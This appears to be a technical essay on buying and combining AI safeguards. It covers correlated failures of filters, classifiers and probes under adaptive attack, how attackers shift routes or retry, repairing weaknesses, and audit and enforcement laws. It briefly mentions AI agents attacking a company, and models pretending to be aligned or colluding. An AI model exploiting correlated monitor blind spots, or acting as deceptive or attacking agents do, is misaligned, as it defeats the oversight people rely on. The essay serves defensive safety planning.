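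Putting a system to a new use is another reason to pay for more testing. Srivastava's rules never allow evidence to carry over from a version with less authority or closer human supervision. Evidence can carry over to a higher volume, but only up to six times as high and only if someone has stated and evaluated the reasons for expecting similar results. The refund recommender had approval to expand but lost it in the simulation when Srivastava raised its volume tenfold, doubled its $500 limit, or had staff review only a sample of its recommendations.

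A newly discovered weakness should prompt an immediate retest. Under Srivastava's rules, a failed test of a control cancels any earlier pass, and a pass expires after 180 days even if nothing seems to have changed. The six-fold limit and the 180 days are his own proposals, and no field evidence supports them. A developer whose system changes every week will probably want a shorter period.

The system may be running during a retest. If a newly published attack lowers the chance that P is sound from 50% to 30%, P removes only 31.5% of the loss on average, and the developer has reason to restrict the system before the new results arrive. The developer should decide who can order the restriction before such an attack appears, because by the time it does, customers will depend on the system and some staff would prefer to wait for more data.

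## Combining verified and cheap safeguards

After buying P for $2m, the developer in the worked example still has $9m. That isn't enough for V, but it would easily pay for a second cheap safeguard. The second safeguard would help only to the extent that it catches cases P misses.

### The chance that both miss

Suppose safeguards A and B check the same harmful cases, and harm occurs only if both miss. If each misses 10% of the cases, the share that gets past both is often higher than the 1% expected if their misses were independent, because a case that one safeguard misses is often hard for the other to catch.

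Let θ<sub>A</sub>(x) be the chance that A misses case x, and θ<sub>B</sub>(x) the chance that B does. Averaging these over all harmful cases gives the miss rates m<sub>A</sub> and m<sub>B</sub>. If chance alone decides which safeguard misses a given case, both miss it with probability θ<sub>A</sub>(x) × θ<sub>B</sub>(x). The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

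P(both miss) = m<sub>A</sub> × m<sub>B</sub> + Cov(θ<sub>A</sub>, θ<sub>B</sub>).

The covariance is positive when the cases that are hard for A tend to be hard for B too. For example, say 90% of cases are easy and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while 10% are hard and each misses 60% of those. Each safeguard then misses 6.9% of cases overall, and multiplying suggests that both miss 0.48%. The true figure is

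0.9 × 0.01² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 3.6%,

which is more than seven times as high. Once A has missed a case, there is an 87% chance that it is a hard one, so B has a 52% chance of missing it too.

The formula comes from research on whether versions of a program written by separate teams fail on different inputs, as engineers had hoped. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, treated each version as a random pick from all the programs that programmers might write for the task, and defined θ(x) as the share of those programs that fail on input x. Two such versions have the same θ, so the covariance becomes the variance of θ, which is never negative. Even if the teams never speak to each other, their versions fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which is unlikely.

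Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, allowed the versions to come from different development methods, each with its own θ. This lowers the chance of simultaneous failure. The covariance can be negative if the cases that are hard for A are easy for B. However, Littlewood and Povyakalo (2012), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, knew of no way to claim this with high confidence for a particular system. They also think estimating the covariance from tests is about as hard as measuring joint failures directly. A developer who can run both safeguards on the same cases should therefore count how many get past both.

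### Adding a second cheap safeguard

Suppose the developer can also buy Q, a second safeguard with the same price, coverage and effectiveness as P. Each is equally likely to stop 70% or 20% of harmful cases, so each misses 55% on average. Together they cost $4m.

If their misses are independent, both miss 0.55 × 0.55 = 30.25% of the cases they cover. They cover 90% of the loss, so they remove

0.90 × (1 − 0.3025) ≈ 62.8% of the loss.

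But the developer doubts P because its tests may not represent real use. If Q's supplier used the same public prompts, the doubt applies to both. Either both are 70% effective and jointly miss 0.3² = 9% of cases, or both are 20% effective and jointly miss 0.8² = 64%. The average is 36.5%, so they remove

0.90 × (1 − 0.365) ≈ 57.2% of the loss.

In the worst case, Q misses exactly the cases that P misses. Together they then miss 55% of cases and remove 40.5% of the loss, the same as P alone.

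| How the misses relate | Covariance | Both miss | P and Q remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 30.25% | 62.8% |
| Same doubt about testing | 0.0625 | 36.5% | 57.2% |
| Always together | 0.2475 | 55% | 40.5% |

Shared doubt seems the most realistic of the three assumptions for two products with the same kind of evidence. Under it, Q prevents almost $17m of loss a year for $2m. Q would break even by preventing just $2m, so it is worth buying unless it nearly duplicates P.

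Wrongful refusals also add up when either safeguard can block a request. If P and Q each refuse 1% of harmless requests, together they refuse up to 2%. The total is lower if they refuse some of the same harmless requests, so the overlap that weakens protection also reduces wrongful refusals.

### What V would add

V and P together cost $12m, which is $1m over the budget. Suppose P covers everything that V covers. In the 40% of the loss that both cover, harm gets through only if V's assumptions fail and P misses the case. If the two are independent, the probability is 0.05 × 0.55 = 2.75%. P alone covers another 50% of the loss and stops 45% of the cases there. Together they remove

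0.40 × (1 − 0.0275) + 0.50 × 0.45 = 61.4% of the loss.

V and P cost $8m more than P and Q. If P and Q miss independently, the extra spending has no benefit, because V and P remove 1.4 percentage points less. If the same doubt applies to P and Q, the extra $8m reduces the loss by only about $4.25m, so it still isn't worth spending. It is worth spending only if P and Q fail together much more often than that doubt implies. If they always fail together, V and P are better by $20.9m.

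V makes the result much more predictable. Even if P missed every case in the situations where V failed, V and P would still remove 60.5% of the loss, less than one percentage point below what they would remove if their failures were independent. The same kind of overlap would lower the figure for P and Q by more than 22 percentage points.

With another $3m, the developer would have a budget of $14m and could buy all three safeguards. If the doubt about P and Q is shared, all three together remove 71.0%, so adding V to P and Q prevents $13.9m of loss for $10m. V is therefore a reasonable addition to P and Q, even though it is a poor replacement for Q, and the developer could use this to ask for the extra $3m.

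Cheap safeguards are less suitable when the company has set a hard limit on risk. In the earlier example, the system has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $20bn catastrophe, and the company wants at most one in 10,000. If all the safeguards cover this catastrophe, V and P together reduce the chance to about one in 36,000. P and Q together reduce it to one in 2,700 if the same doubt applies to both, and to one in 3,300 if they are independent. Four independent safeguards like P would meet the limit for $8m. If the same doubt applied to all of them, the company would need eight, costing $16m, and V alone would be cheaper.

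### A tested safeguard beside a possibly perfect one

Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, has two systems that can shut down its reactor. The main one runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much software had no faults, so it was required to fail at most once in 1,000 demands. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so one could hope that its design has no faults.

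Littlewood and Rushby (2012) worked out what someone can claim about such a pair in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*. Suppose a tested safeguard A misses a harmful case with probability 0.01, and a simple safeguard B has a 0.05 probability of being imperfect. "Perfect" means that B would never fail in a way that matters, however long it was used.

Both can miss a case only if A misses it and B is imperfect. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect B misses everything that A misses. B is either perfect or imperfect for all cases at once, so learning that it is imperfect gives no reason to think that A will miss this particular case. Multiplying is therefore valid, and the chance that both miss is at most

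0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005.

The developer doesn't need to know the covariance. If B were an ordinary tested safeguard with a miss rate of 0.05, it might miss every case that A misses, and the two could jointly miss up to 0.01 of cases, 20 times as many. The calculation for V and P uses the same reasoning, with 0.05 as the probability that V's assumptions fail.

The result holds only if each safeguard can stop the harm by itself, and the two should share as little machinery as possible. The bound applies only to cases that both cover, which account for 40% of the loss for V and P. A's miss rate must come from cases that represent real use. The 0.05 must include every way B could fail, such as a wrong specification, and not only mistakes in the proof. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, judged that wrong requirements were the main source of failure in safety-critical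 systems.

The harder problem is that nobody knows the 0.01 and the 0.05 exactly, and one discovery can raise both. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood what the system must prevent, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby put all such doubts into a separate probability C that something defeats both safeguards. If P<sub>A</sub> and P<sub>B</sub> are the assessor's probabilities that A misses and that B is imperfect when no such cause exists, the bound becomes

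C + (1 − C) × P<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>.

In their own example, C is one in 100,000, P<sub>A</sub> is one in 1,000 and P<sub>B</sub> is one in 100. The bound is about two in 100,000, and half of it comes from C. With the earlier figures of 0.01 and 0.05, a 1% shared doubt would raise the bound from 0.05% to about 1.05%, and improving either safeguard would then hardly lower it. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on experience at the Large Hadron Collider, similarly argues that when physical barriers each rarely fail by themselves, even a small common cause can account for most joint failures.

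C is also the hardest of the three to estimate. Littlewood and Povyakalo offer a way to avoid estimating it, which they summarise as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". Someone who is 95% confident that A misses fewer than one case in 10,000, and 90% confident that B's chance of being imperfect is below one in 10,000, can be 85% confident that the pair misses fewer than one case in 100 million. But the remaining 15% doubt may matter more than the tiny failure rate. In one of their examples, 95% confidence in each of two strong claims guarantees only that the average failure rate is below about 5%.

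Littlewood and Rushby recount a 2005 incident on an Airbus A340 that shows how the parts coordinating two safeguards can cause both to fail. Two engines stopped on a flight from Hong Kong to London because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers could pump fuel between tanks, and the aircraft used whichever seemed healthier, but a fault kept the active computer's commands from reaching the pumps. A separate component monitored fuel levels, but the aircraft discarded its warnings unless both computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Both the pumping and the warning failed because the aircraft wrongly counted the faulty computer as healthy.

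A developer should look for similar connections between V and P. If both check requests at the same gateway, an engineer who connects a tool by another route bypasses both. If P can clear a request without V checking it, V no longer protects against P's mistakes.

### How alike safeguards fail in practice

Safeguards for language models seem to fail together. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven layers of defence around one open model, including two text filters, a safety classifier and two probes. One attacker adapted its methods to the defences. For each pair of layers, the researchers calculated φ, the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent. It ranged from 0.30 to 0.75 across the 15 pairs for which they could measure it. More attacks got past all the layers than multiplying the miss rates would predict.

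When the researchers grouped the attacks by difficulty, almost all of the correlation between different kinds of layer disappeared. This fits Eckhardt and Lee's explanation that some cases are hard for every layer. The result offers little reassurance to a developer whose attackers can choose those cases.

Correlations of this size would change the choice between V and Q. Suppose φ is 0.3 for P and Q, whether or not their tests represent real use. If each misses a fraction m of cases, the fraction that both miss is m² + 0.3 × m × (1 − m). This is 15.3% if both are 70% effective and 68.8% if both are 20% effective, or 42.1% on average. P and Q would remove only 52.2% of the loss. V and P would remove 9.2 points more, barely enough to justify the extra $8m. But the measurements come from one model under adaptive attack, so P and Q might fail together less often when users cause harm by accident.

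Few developers have figures like these. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) finds that people working on language-model safeguards combine them without measuring whether their errors differ. The simplest measure is the double-fault rate, the share of cases that both safeguards miss. Calculating it requires each safeguard's verdict on every test case, so a developer should ask suppliers for those verdicts as well as total scores.

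Safeguards from two suppliers can still make the same errors, as can safeguards built with different AI models. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested programs that people had written separately to the same specification, and found that the programs did not fail independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) reports a repeat of this experiment with 48 programs written by five coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. The programs still had substantial failures in common. If similar models write a safeguard, attack it and judge the results, they may all overlook the same weakness.

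Without measurements, a developer can at least list the conditions that would defeat each safeguard and look for conditions that would defeat more than one. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) compares seven techniques meant to make AI systems pursue what people want against seven failure modes, including sudden jumps in capability, systems that pretend to share human goals, and collusion between AI systems.

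The three cheapest techniques had the most failure modes in common. They train a model on ratings from people, ratings from another AI system, or labels from a weaker supervisor. All three had the same five failure modes, and the second and third were also vulnerable to collusion. All three fit into the usual way of training language models, which helps explain both their low cost and their common weaknesses.

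Debate and representation engineering complemented each other better. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides in front of a human judge. Representation engineering changes the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Dung and Mai judged that debate could expose a system that only pretended to be aligned, while representation engineering might not. But representation engineering seemed to withstand several conditions that would defeat debate, such as collusion. Both could fail if a model learned good behaviour in training but generalised it badly.

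These are judgements, not measurements, by two researchers who call their analysis exploratory. Their text and table seem to disagree about whether one technique is vulnerable to deception and collusion. Counting shared failure modes also doesn't account for how likely each one is, so two techniques that share five unlikely weaknesses may be a better pair than two that share one likely weakness.

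Anthropic's tests provide some evidence that different kinds of safeguard complement each other. Cunningham and colleagues gave about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges to a probe, which reads the guarded model's activations, and to two separate classifiers of different sizes, then compared how each ranked the exchanges by suspiciousness. The two classifiers' rankings resembled each other more than the probe's resembled the larger classifier's. All three were trained on similar examples, so the difference probably comes from what they read.

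Similar rankings don't necessarily mean that two safeguards miss the same attacks, so the success rates are better evidence. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier stopped more attacks than averaging those of the two classifiers, when every combination refused the same share of ordinary conversations. However, the team chose the weights for each average using the same exchanges it tested them on, which probably makes all the pairs look somewhat better than they are. The attacks were also old, and nobody had designed them to defeat the new combinations.

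A developer choosing a safeguard to combine with P may therefore do better with a different kind, even if it is weaker than Q. With shared doubt, P and Q together miss 36.5% of cases. A safeguard whose misses are independent of P's would match this with a miss rate of about 66% (0.365 / 0.55), so it would need to stop only 34% of cases on average, compared with Q's 45%.

### Reserving verification for a few actions

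V might also become affordable if the developer verified less. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post, proposes using very expensive and reliable AI systems only for the small share of tasks, under 1%, that could lead to catastrophe. If a safe system costs 100 times as much to run as an ordinary one and handles 0.1% of actions, average cost rises by only about 10%:

0.999 × 1 + 0.001 × 100 ≈ 1.10.

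The calculation is right, but it covers only the cost. The benefit depends on how much of the expected loss comes from those actions. The proposal is very attractive if they account for 40% of it, but mostly a waste of money if risk is spread evenly and they account for only 0.1%. The post says risk may be spread too widely for this to work, but predicts that developers can usually avoid the problem with some effort. That seems plausible for agents that move money or change databases, but less so for a chatbot, where harmful advice could appear in any conversation.

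The saving also works differently for a proof, because most of its cost comes before anyone uses it. Applying V to fewer actions would save little unless the developer also shortened the specification. Suppose half of V's rules account for three quarters of its coverage, and proving only those rules costs $5m. This narrower version would cover 30% of the loss, and the developer could buy it along with P and Q for $9m. With shared doubt about P and Q, the three would remove

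0.30 × (1 − 0.05 × 0.365) + 0.60 × (1 − 0.365) ≈ 67.6% of the loss.

That is 10.4 points more than P and Q alone for an extra $5m, and it fits the $11m budget. The prices are hypothetical, but proof effort tends to grow faster than the length of the specification, so a developer should ask for a quote on verifying only the most important rules.

The developer can find those rules by working backwards from the worst losses, as safety engineers do in a hazard analysis. For each loss, it lists the sequences of events that could cause it and looks for a step they all share. For the payment agent, that step is the payment software, because the money has to leave through it whatever misled the agent. Verifying this step also protects against causes nobody has thought of. Littlewood and Rushby similarly recommend that a simple monitor check the main safety claims about the whole system, because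 the mistakes are often in the detailed requirements for individual components.

If no such step exists, the developer may be able to create one. The forum post compares this to a company that gives a few trusted employees access to its bank account and makes everyone else send them requests. A developer could likewise take passwords and payment details away from its agents and give them to a single service that carries out approved requests. This may be slower and less convenient, but it gives engineers a rule they can check in place of a vague worry about the agent's judgement.

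The developer also has to decide how the system recognises a high-consequence action. If a classifier makes that decision, the arrangement is a cascade, and the verified safeguard never runs on the actions the classifier misses. It is safer to use facts that ordinary software can read, such as which tool the agent is calling, which account it would change and how much money it would move.

Because many small payments can add up to a large loss, the rule should also cap the total over a day or a month. For harms that have no such limit or common step, the developer still has to rely on P and Q.

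## How attackers and incentives change the choice

The calculations for V and P assume that the developer's choice of safeguard doesn't change where harmful cases arise. This is reasonable for accidents. An agent that misreads invoices will misread about as many after the developer verifies its access to the customer database. Attackers, however, look for the least protected route, so a safeguard on one route can shift attacks to another.

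### When attackers can choose their route

Game theorists model this situation as a Stackelberg game, in which one side, the leader, commits to a strategy and the other observes it and chooses its best response. Here the defender leads by committing to its safeguards, so it should judge each safeguard by the loss that remains after the attacker responds.

This example is separate from V and P. A company's systems can be attacked by two routes, and a successful attack by either costs the company 100. Each attacker makes one attempt. The company can verify one route so that 95% of attempts there fail, put a cheap safeguard on each route that stops 45% of attempts, or verify a point that both routes must pass through. The table compares attackers with accidents that would also cost 100 and are equally likely on either route.

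| Safeguard | Expected loss from accidents | Expected loss from attackers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Verified, on one route | 52.5 | 100 |
| Cheap, on both routes | 55 | 55 |
| Verified, at the common point | 5 | 5 |

Verifying one route protects slightly better against accidents than the cheap safeguard does, but it doesn't stop attackers, who take the other route. The cheap safeguard would be the better choice if attackers accounted for more than about 5% of the expected loss. The verified safeguard at the point both routes share is by far the best option, provided that engineers haven't overlooked a third route.

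Unlike a proof, a team of reviewers can move between routes, so the company could also have the team watch one of the two routes, picked at random each day so that attackers can't predict it. If the team stops 95% of attempts on the route it watches and none on the other, attackers succeed 52.5% of the time whichever route they choose.

The choice also depends on what it costs attackers to switch routes, which may require new tools, a stolen password or months of work. Suppose every attacker starts on the route that the company verifies, and a success is worth 100 to the attacker as well. Staying yields 5 on average, while switching yields 100 minus the cost of switching, so attackers switch if that cost is below 95. If a success is worth only 20 to them, a switching cost of 19 is enough to keep them where they are. The company therefore needs to estimate what attackers gain, which may be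 much less than what it loses.

Some attackers will find switching easier than others. If a share q of them switch and the rest stay, the expected loss is

100 × q + 5 × (1 − q) = 5 + 95 × q.

This is less than the cheap safeguard's 55 as long as fewer than 53% switch. But the share who switch can rise suddenly, for instance when someone publishes a working method for the other route.

For V, the developer should ask whether attackers could cause the same losses in ways that V doesn't check. If they could do this for a quarter of the loss V covers, V would remove 0.30 × 0.95 = 28.5% of the total loss instead of 38%. P would still remove 40.5% if those attackers stayed within its much wider coverage. V would then remove more than P only if the chance that P's tests represent real use were below 23%, compared with 44% when V removes 38%.

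Repeated attempts are a bigger problem for P. If a safeguard stops 45% of attempts and chance alone decides which ones, an attacker who can try three times will succeed 91% of the time, which would raise the 55 in the table to 91. Trying again doesn't help against V as long as V's assumptions hold. A developer that relies on P against attackers therefore also needs a way to limit retries, such as banning accounts, and should include its cost in P's price.

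### Finding and repairing weaknesses

A developer can also respond to attackers by repairing the weaknesses they exploit. In *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, Majumdar and Chavan (2026) study when such repairs give enough protection and how much repair is worthwhile.

They begin with a fixed, finite number of possible attacks, N, and show that three conditions are sufficient for the defence to stop all of them eventually. In every round of testing, each attack that still works must have at least some fixed chance ε of being found. The developer must repair every weakness that testers find, and later updates must not undo earlier repairs. An attack then survives t rounds with probability at most (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>, so the probability that any attack still works is at most

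N × (1 − ε)<sup>t</sup>.

The developer needs at most ln(N/δ)/ε rounds to bring this probability down to δ. With 10,000 attacks and a 1% chance of finding each one per round, the developer can be 95% sure of having stopped them all after about 1,220 rounds. A million attacks would take only about 1,680 rounds at the same chance of discovery, but halving that chance would double the number of rounds.

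A tester may struggle to maintain a 1% chance of finding every one of a million attacks. If each round tries one of 10,000 attacks at random, and each repair stops only that attack, stopping them all takes about 98,000 rounds on average. If the attacks belong to 100 families of equal size and each repair stops a whole family, stopping them all takes about 520 rounds. A buyer should therefore ask whether the supplier of a cheap safeguard blocks individual prompts or removes the weakness they exploit.

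Imperfect repairs slow this process without preventing it, as long as failed repairs don't damage earlier protection. Reducing the testing effort can be worse. If the chance of finding a particular attack is 10% in the first year and halves every year after that, there is about an 81% chance that nobody ever finds it. Majumdar and Chavan's guarantee allows the chance of discovery to decline, but only if it declines slowly enough that the yearly chances add up to infinity.

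The guarantee is also weaker if the number of possible attacks keeps growing, as it does when a developer lets its system handle longer conversations or use more tools. Each attack will eventually stop working, but at any given time another may still work, and an attacker needs only one. Incident reports can't solve this problem because they arrive after the harm.

In the second half of the paper, the defender and the attacker race to find a vulnerability. The defender commits to m, the rate at which it finds vulnerabilities before an attack, and μ, the rate at which it repairs the system after one. The attacker observes both rates and decides how much effort to spend searching. Let v be the attacker's gain per unit of time the system stays compromised, r the rate of discovery per unit of effort, and c the cost of that effort.

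A small amount of effort a has a chance of about a × r/m of winning the race. The system then stays compromised for 1/μ on average, so the attacker can expect to gain a × vr/(mμ) at a cost of a × c. Searching isn't worthwhile if

m × μ ≥ v × r / c.

In the paper's main numerical example, the right-hand side is 4 and both of the defender's rates start at 1. Attacks succeed half the time. The defender can deter them by doubling both rates or by quadrupling either one. If each one-unit increase costs the same for either rate, doubling both is cheaper because it takes two increases instead of three.

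Deterrence can cost more than the losses it prevents. At one set of prices, the best investment reduces the probability of compromise only from 50% to 33%, and attackers keep searching. Incident counts may also not show improvement. When attacks are cheap, a defender who can pay for faster repair suffers a compromise just as often as one who can pay only for better discovery, 58% of the time in one comparison, but the average time compromised is 0.25 units instead of 0.58.

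Majumdar and Chavan chose these values for illustration and didn't calibrate them to real attacks. Their simulations draw random numbers from the same model, so the close agreement with theory confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real attackers. They also treat loss as proportional to how long a compromise lasts, which fits a fraud that continues until someone stops it better than a catastrophe that is complete before anyone can respond.

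### Checking that repairs worked

A developer can use the sufficient conditions only if it can tell whether they hold. Majumdar and Chavan point out that a detector's alarm doesn't prove there was a weakness, and that calling an update a repair doesn't prove it removed one. They want each failure record to include the input and its context, the system's response, the versions of the system and its defences, and the criterion the response violated. Without a stated criterion, a developer might appear to repair a failure just by relabelling it.

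If a system's answers vary at random, one retest in which an attack fails proves little. By the rule of three, it takes about 300 independent retests with no successful attack to support a claim that the attack now works at most 1% of the time.

To check that updates preserve earlier repairs, Majumdar and Chavan propose a growing collection of attacks that every new version must block, and harmless prompts that it must let through. A filter that blocks everything would fail on the harmless prompts. They built a small demonstration in Lean, the proof language that Cedar's developers also used. This check covers only the prompts in the collection. Extending the guarantee to a family of attacks would need a specification of that family, which cheap safeguards usually lack.

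### What a safety budget means

The worked example assumes that the developer has a fixed budget of $11m and wants to prevent as much loss as possible with it. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* examines when developers actually decide this way.

A developer may fully share the concerns of people worried about AI risk but be in a hurry, perhaps because it believes it would be disastrous if a rival a year behind caught up. It will choose whichever safeguards reduce risk most for their cost. Another developer may care less about these risks but be willing to make concessions up to some total cost. If valuable employees threaten to quit and can choose the concessions, they will ask for the ones they think reduce risk most. "Safety budget" accurately describes both cases, and a larger budget or a cheaper safeguard makes the system safer.

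The description fails when the pressure comes from people with different beliefs or priorities. A developer that wants to satisfy staff who haven't thought much about the risks will choose whatever satisfies them at the lowest cost. Outside assessors have to justify their conclusions to an audience, so both they and the developer concentrate on what the assessors can justify. Legislators have to choose specific measures in advance, partly based on how easy they are to check, and companies lobby to change those measures. Redwood Research thinks these cases may matter more than the simpler ones.

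This kind of pressure could favour either V or P. A board that trusts the word "verified" may insist on V without asking how much of the loss it covers. If a customer's questionnaire covers only whether the company uses a content filter, the company has a reason to buy the cheapest one and no reason to find out whether it stops 70% or 20% of harmful cases. In either case, spending an extra $3m may not improve safety.

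Redwood Research suggests that people who want more safety can try to use a company's wish to look responsible to steer it towards measures that work, or can campaign for particular measures, chosen partly for political feasibility. It also favours measures that still work when a company adopts them half-heartedly and that outsiders can evaluate. A legal limit on total risk would restore companies' incentive to spend efficiently on safety, but Redwood Research considers one unlikely. It expects companies to impose risks so high that no regulator would knowingly accept them, so it would distrust any assessment that put a company within the limit.

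Even a well-informed developer will spend too little if other people bear most of the harm. P costs $2m and prevents $40.5m of loss, so buying it saves the developer money if the developer bears more than 5% of the loss. Adding Q, the second cheap safeguard, costs another $2m and prevents another $16.65m if the same doubt applies to both, so the developer would have to bear at least 12%. Adding V to both costs $10m and prevents another $13.9m, which raises the required share to at least 72%. As more of the harm falls on customers and strangers, a purely self-interested company would drop V first.

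### Competition for performance

Competition can offset the benefit of a better safeguard. In a 2025 talk, *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, Robert Trager described developers as trading security against performance. Longer testing, for example, makes a system safer but delays its release. If someone discovers how to make systems safer at every level of performance, competing developers may give up some of the added safety for more performance.

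For example, P reduces the expected loss from $100m to $59.5m. The developer might then make its product more profitable by giving the agent more users and more authority. If this raises the unprotected loss by 68%, the residual loss returns to $100m, even though P works as well as before.

Trager sees verification as a possible solution, because developers might hold back if they could be sure that their competitors were doing the same. This needs a different kind of verification from V's. The proof behind V concerns a system that the developer controls and can inspect, while a competitor or regulator has to verify a system run by someone who may have reasons to mislead them. A valid proof about a rule engine doesn't show an outsider that the company uses that engine.

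### When skipping verification pays

Suppose a rule requires the developer to buy V, which costs $8m more than P. A developer that secretly buys P instead saves S = $8m. If inspectors examine it with probability p and the penalty is F, it expects to pay p × F, so skipping verification loses money on average if

p × F > S.

With a penalty of $40m, the probability of inspection has to exceed 8/40, or 20%. If inspectors notice the missing safeguard only half the time, it has to exceed 40%. Inspecting more often doesn't help if the penalty is smaller than the saving, because even a developer certain to be caught would pay less than one that complied.

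The penalty can include fines, lost customers, higher insurance premiums and delays to later products. For a large company, the other losses may matter more than the fine, but they depend on outsiders learning what happened. The condition also assumes that the rule requires a safeguard worth buying. Strong enforcement of a bad rule would make a developer buy V even where P prevents more harm.

### What outside auditors examine

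On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of large AI developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a law firm's summary of SB 315. The law applies to companies that train very large models and have annual revenue above $500m. From 2028, each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and hire an outside auditor every year.

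Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an auditor judges whether a company has substantially complied with the law and assesses its internal controls in detail. The audit mainly covers procedures. The auditor can't have a financial interest in the company, and payment can't depend on the result. The company's framework must also describe how it uses third parties to assess how effective its safeguards are, but the law sets no minimum effectiveness and doesn't require the auditor to measure it. An auditor could therefore approve a company that faithfully follows a weak framework.

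A company that breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1m for a first violation and $3m for each later one. If a company had promised in its framework to verify a safeguard and saved $8m by not doing so, its savings would exceed the penalty for a first violation even if it were certain to be caught. For every company the law covers, $1m is less than 0.2% of annual revenue. The company must also publish a summary of the audit and a redacted report, which may deter it more than the penalty. But the penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less in their frameworks.

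The law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn in property damage, from a single incident. The $20bn catastrophe considered earlier might qualify, but wrongful refunds and leaked addresses would not.

California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. According to the official digest of AB 1405, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register of AI auditors by 2029. From then on, only registered auditors may sell or conduct the audits the law covers, and they must meet standards of independence. Its companion law defines such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026). This definition again concerns compliance more than how many attacks a safeguard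 stops.

SB 813 also has the state designate "independent verification organisations" with expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems. Their work could come closer to measuring effectiveness, because applicants must submit the benchmarks and methods they propose to use. But the law doesn't require developers to hire one, and the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. BSA, a software industry body, welcomed late amendments that removed plans for a state commission and minimum safety standards. A developer may still want an assessment, because courts can consider an audit under the law's standards when someone sues over harm.

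Investigators can't easily be independent of a developer when they need its models to investigate. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website. The model that METR used in the investigation came from the same family as one that took part in the attack.

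The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power to examine the safeguards themselves. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to test them, including adversarially, and to reduce the risks they find. Article 92 allows the European Commission to demand access to such a model and evaluate it, either itself or through independent experts. These powers took effect in August 2026. The Commission can use them to measure how well a safeguard works, but it doesn't have to do so for every model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $20bn, the maximum would be $600m. If the chance of incurring that fine exceeded 1.3%, the expected loss would outweigh a saving of $8m.

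The accord that President Trump and six technology companies signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 is voluntary and has no legal force. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These forms of oversight don't by themselves require anyone to test how well a company's safeguards work. A company that breaks the accord pays no fine, so only damage to its reputation could offset what it saves by doing so.
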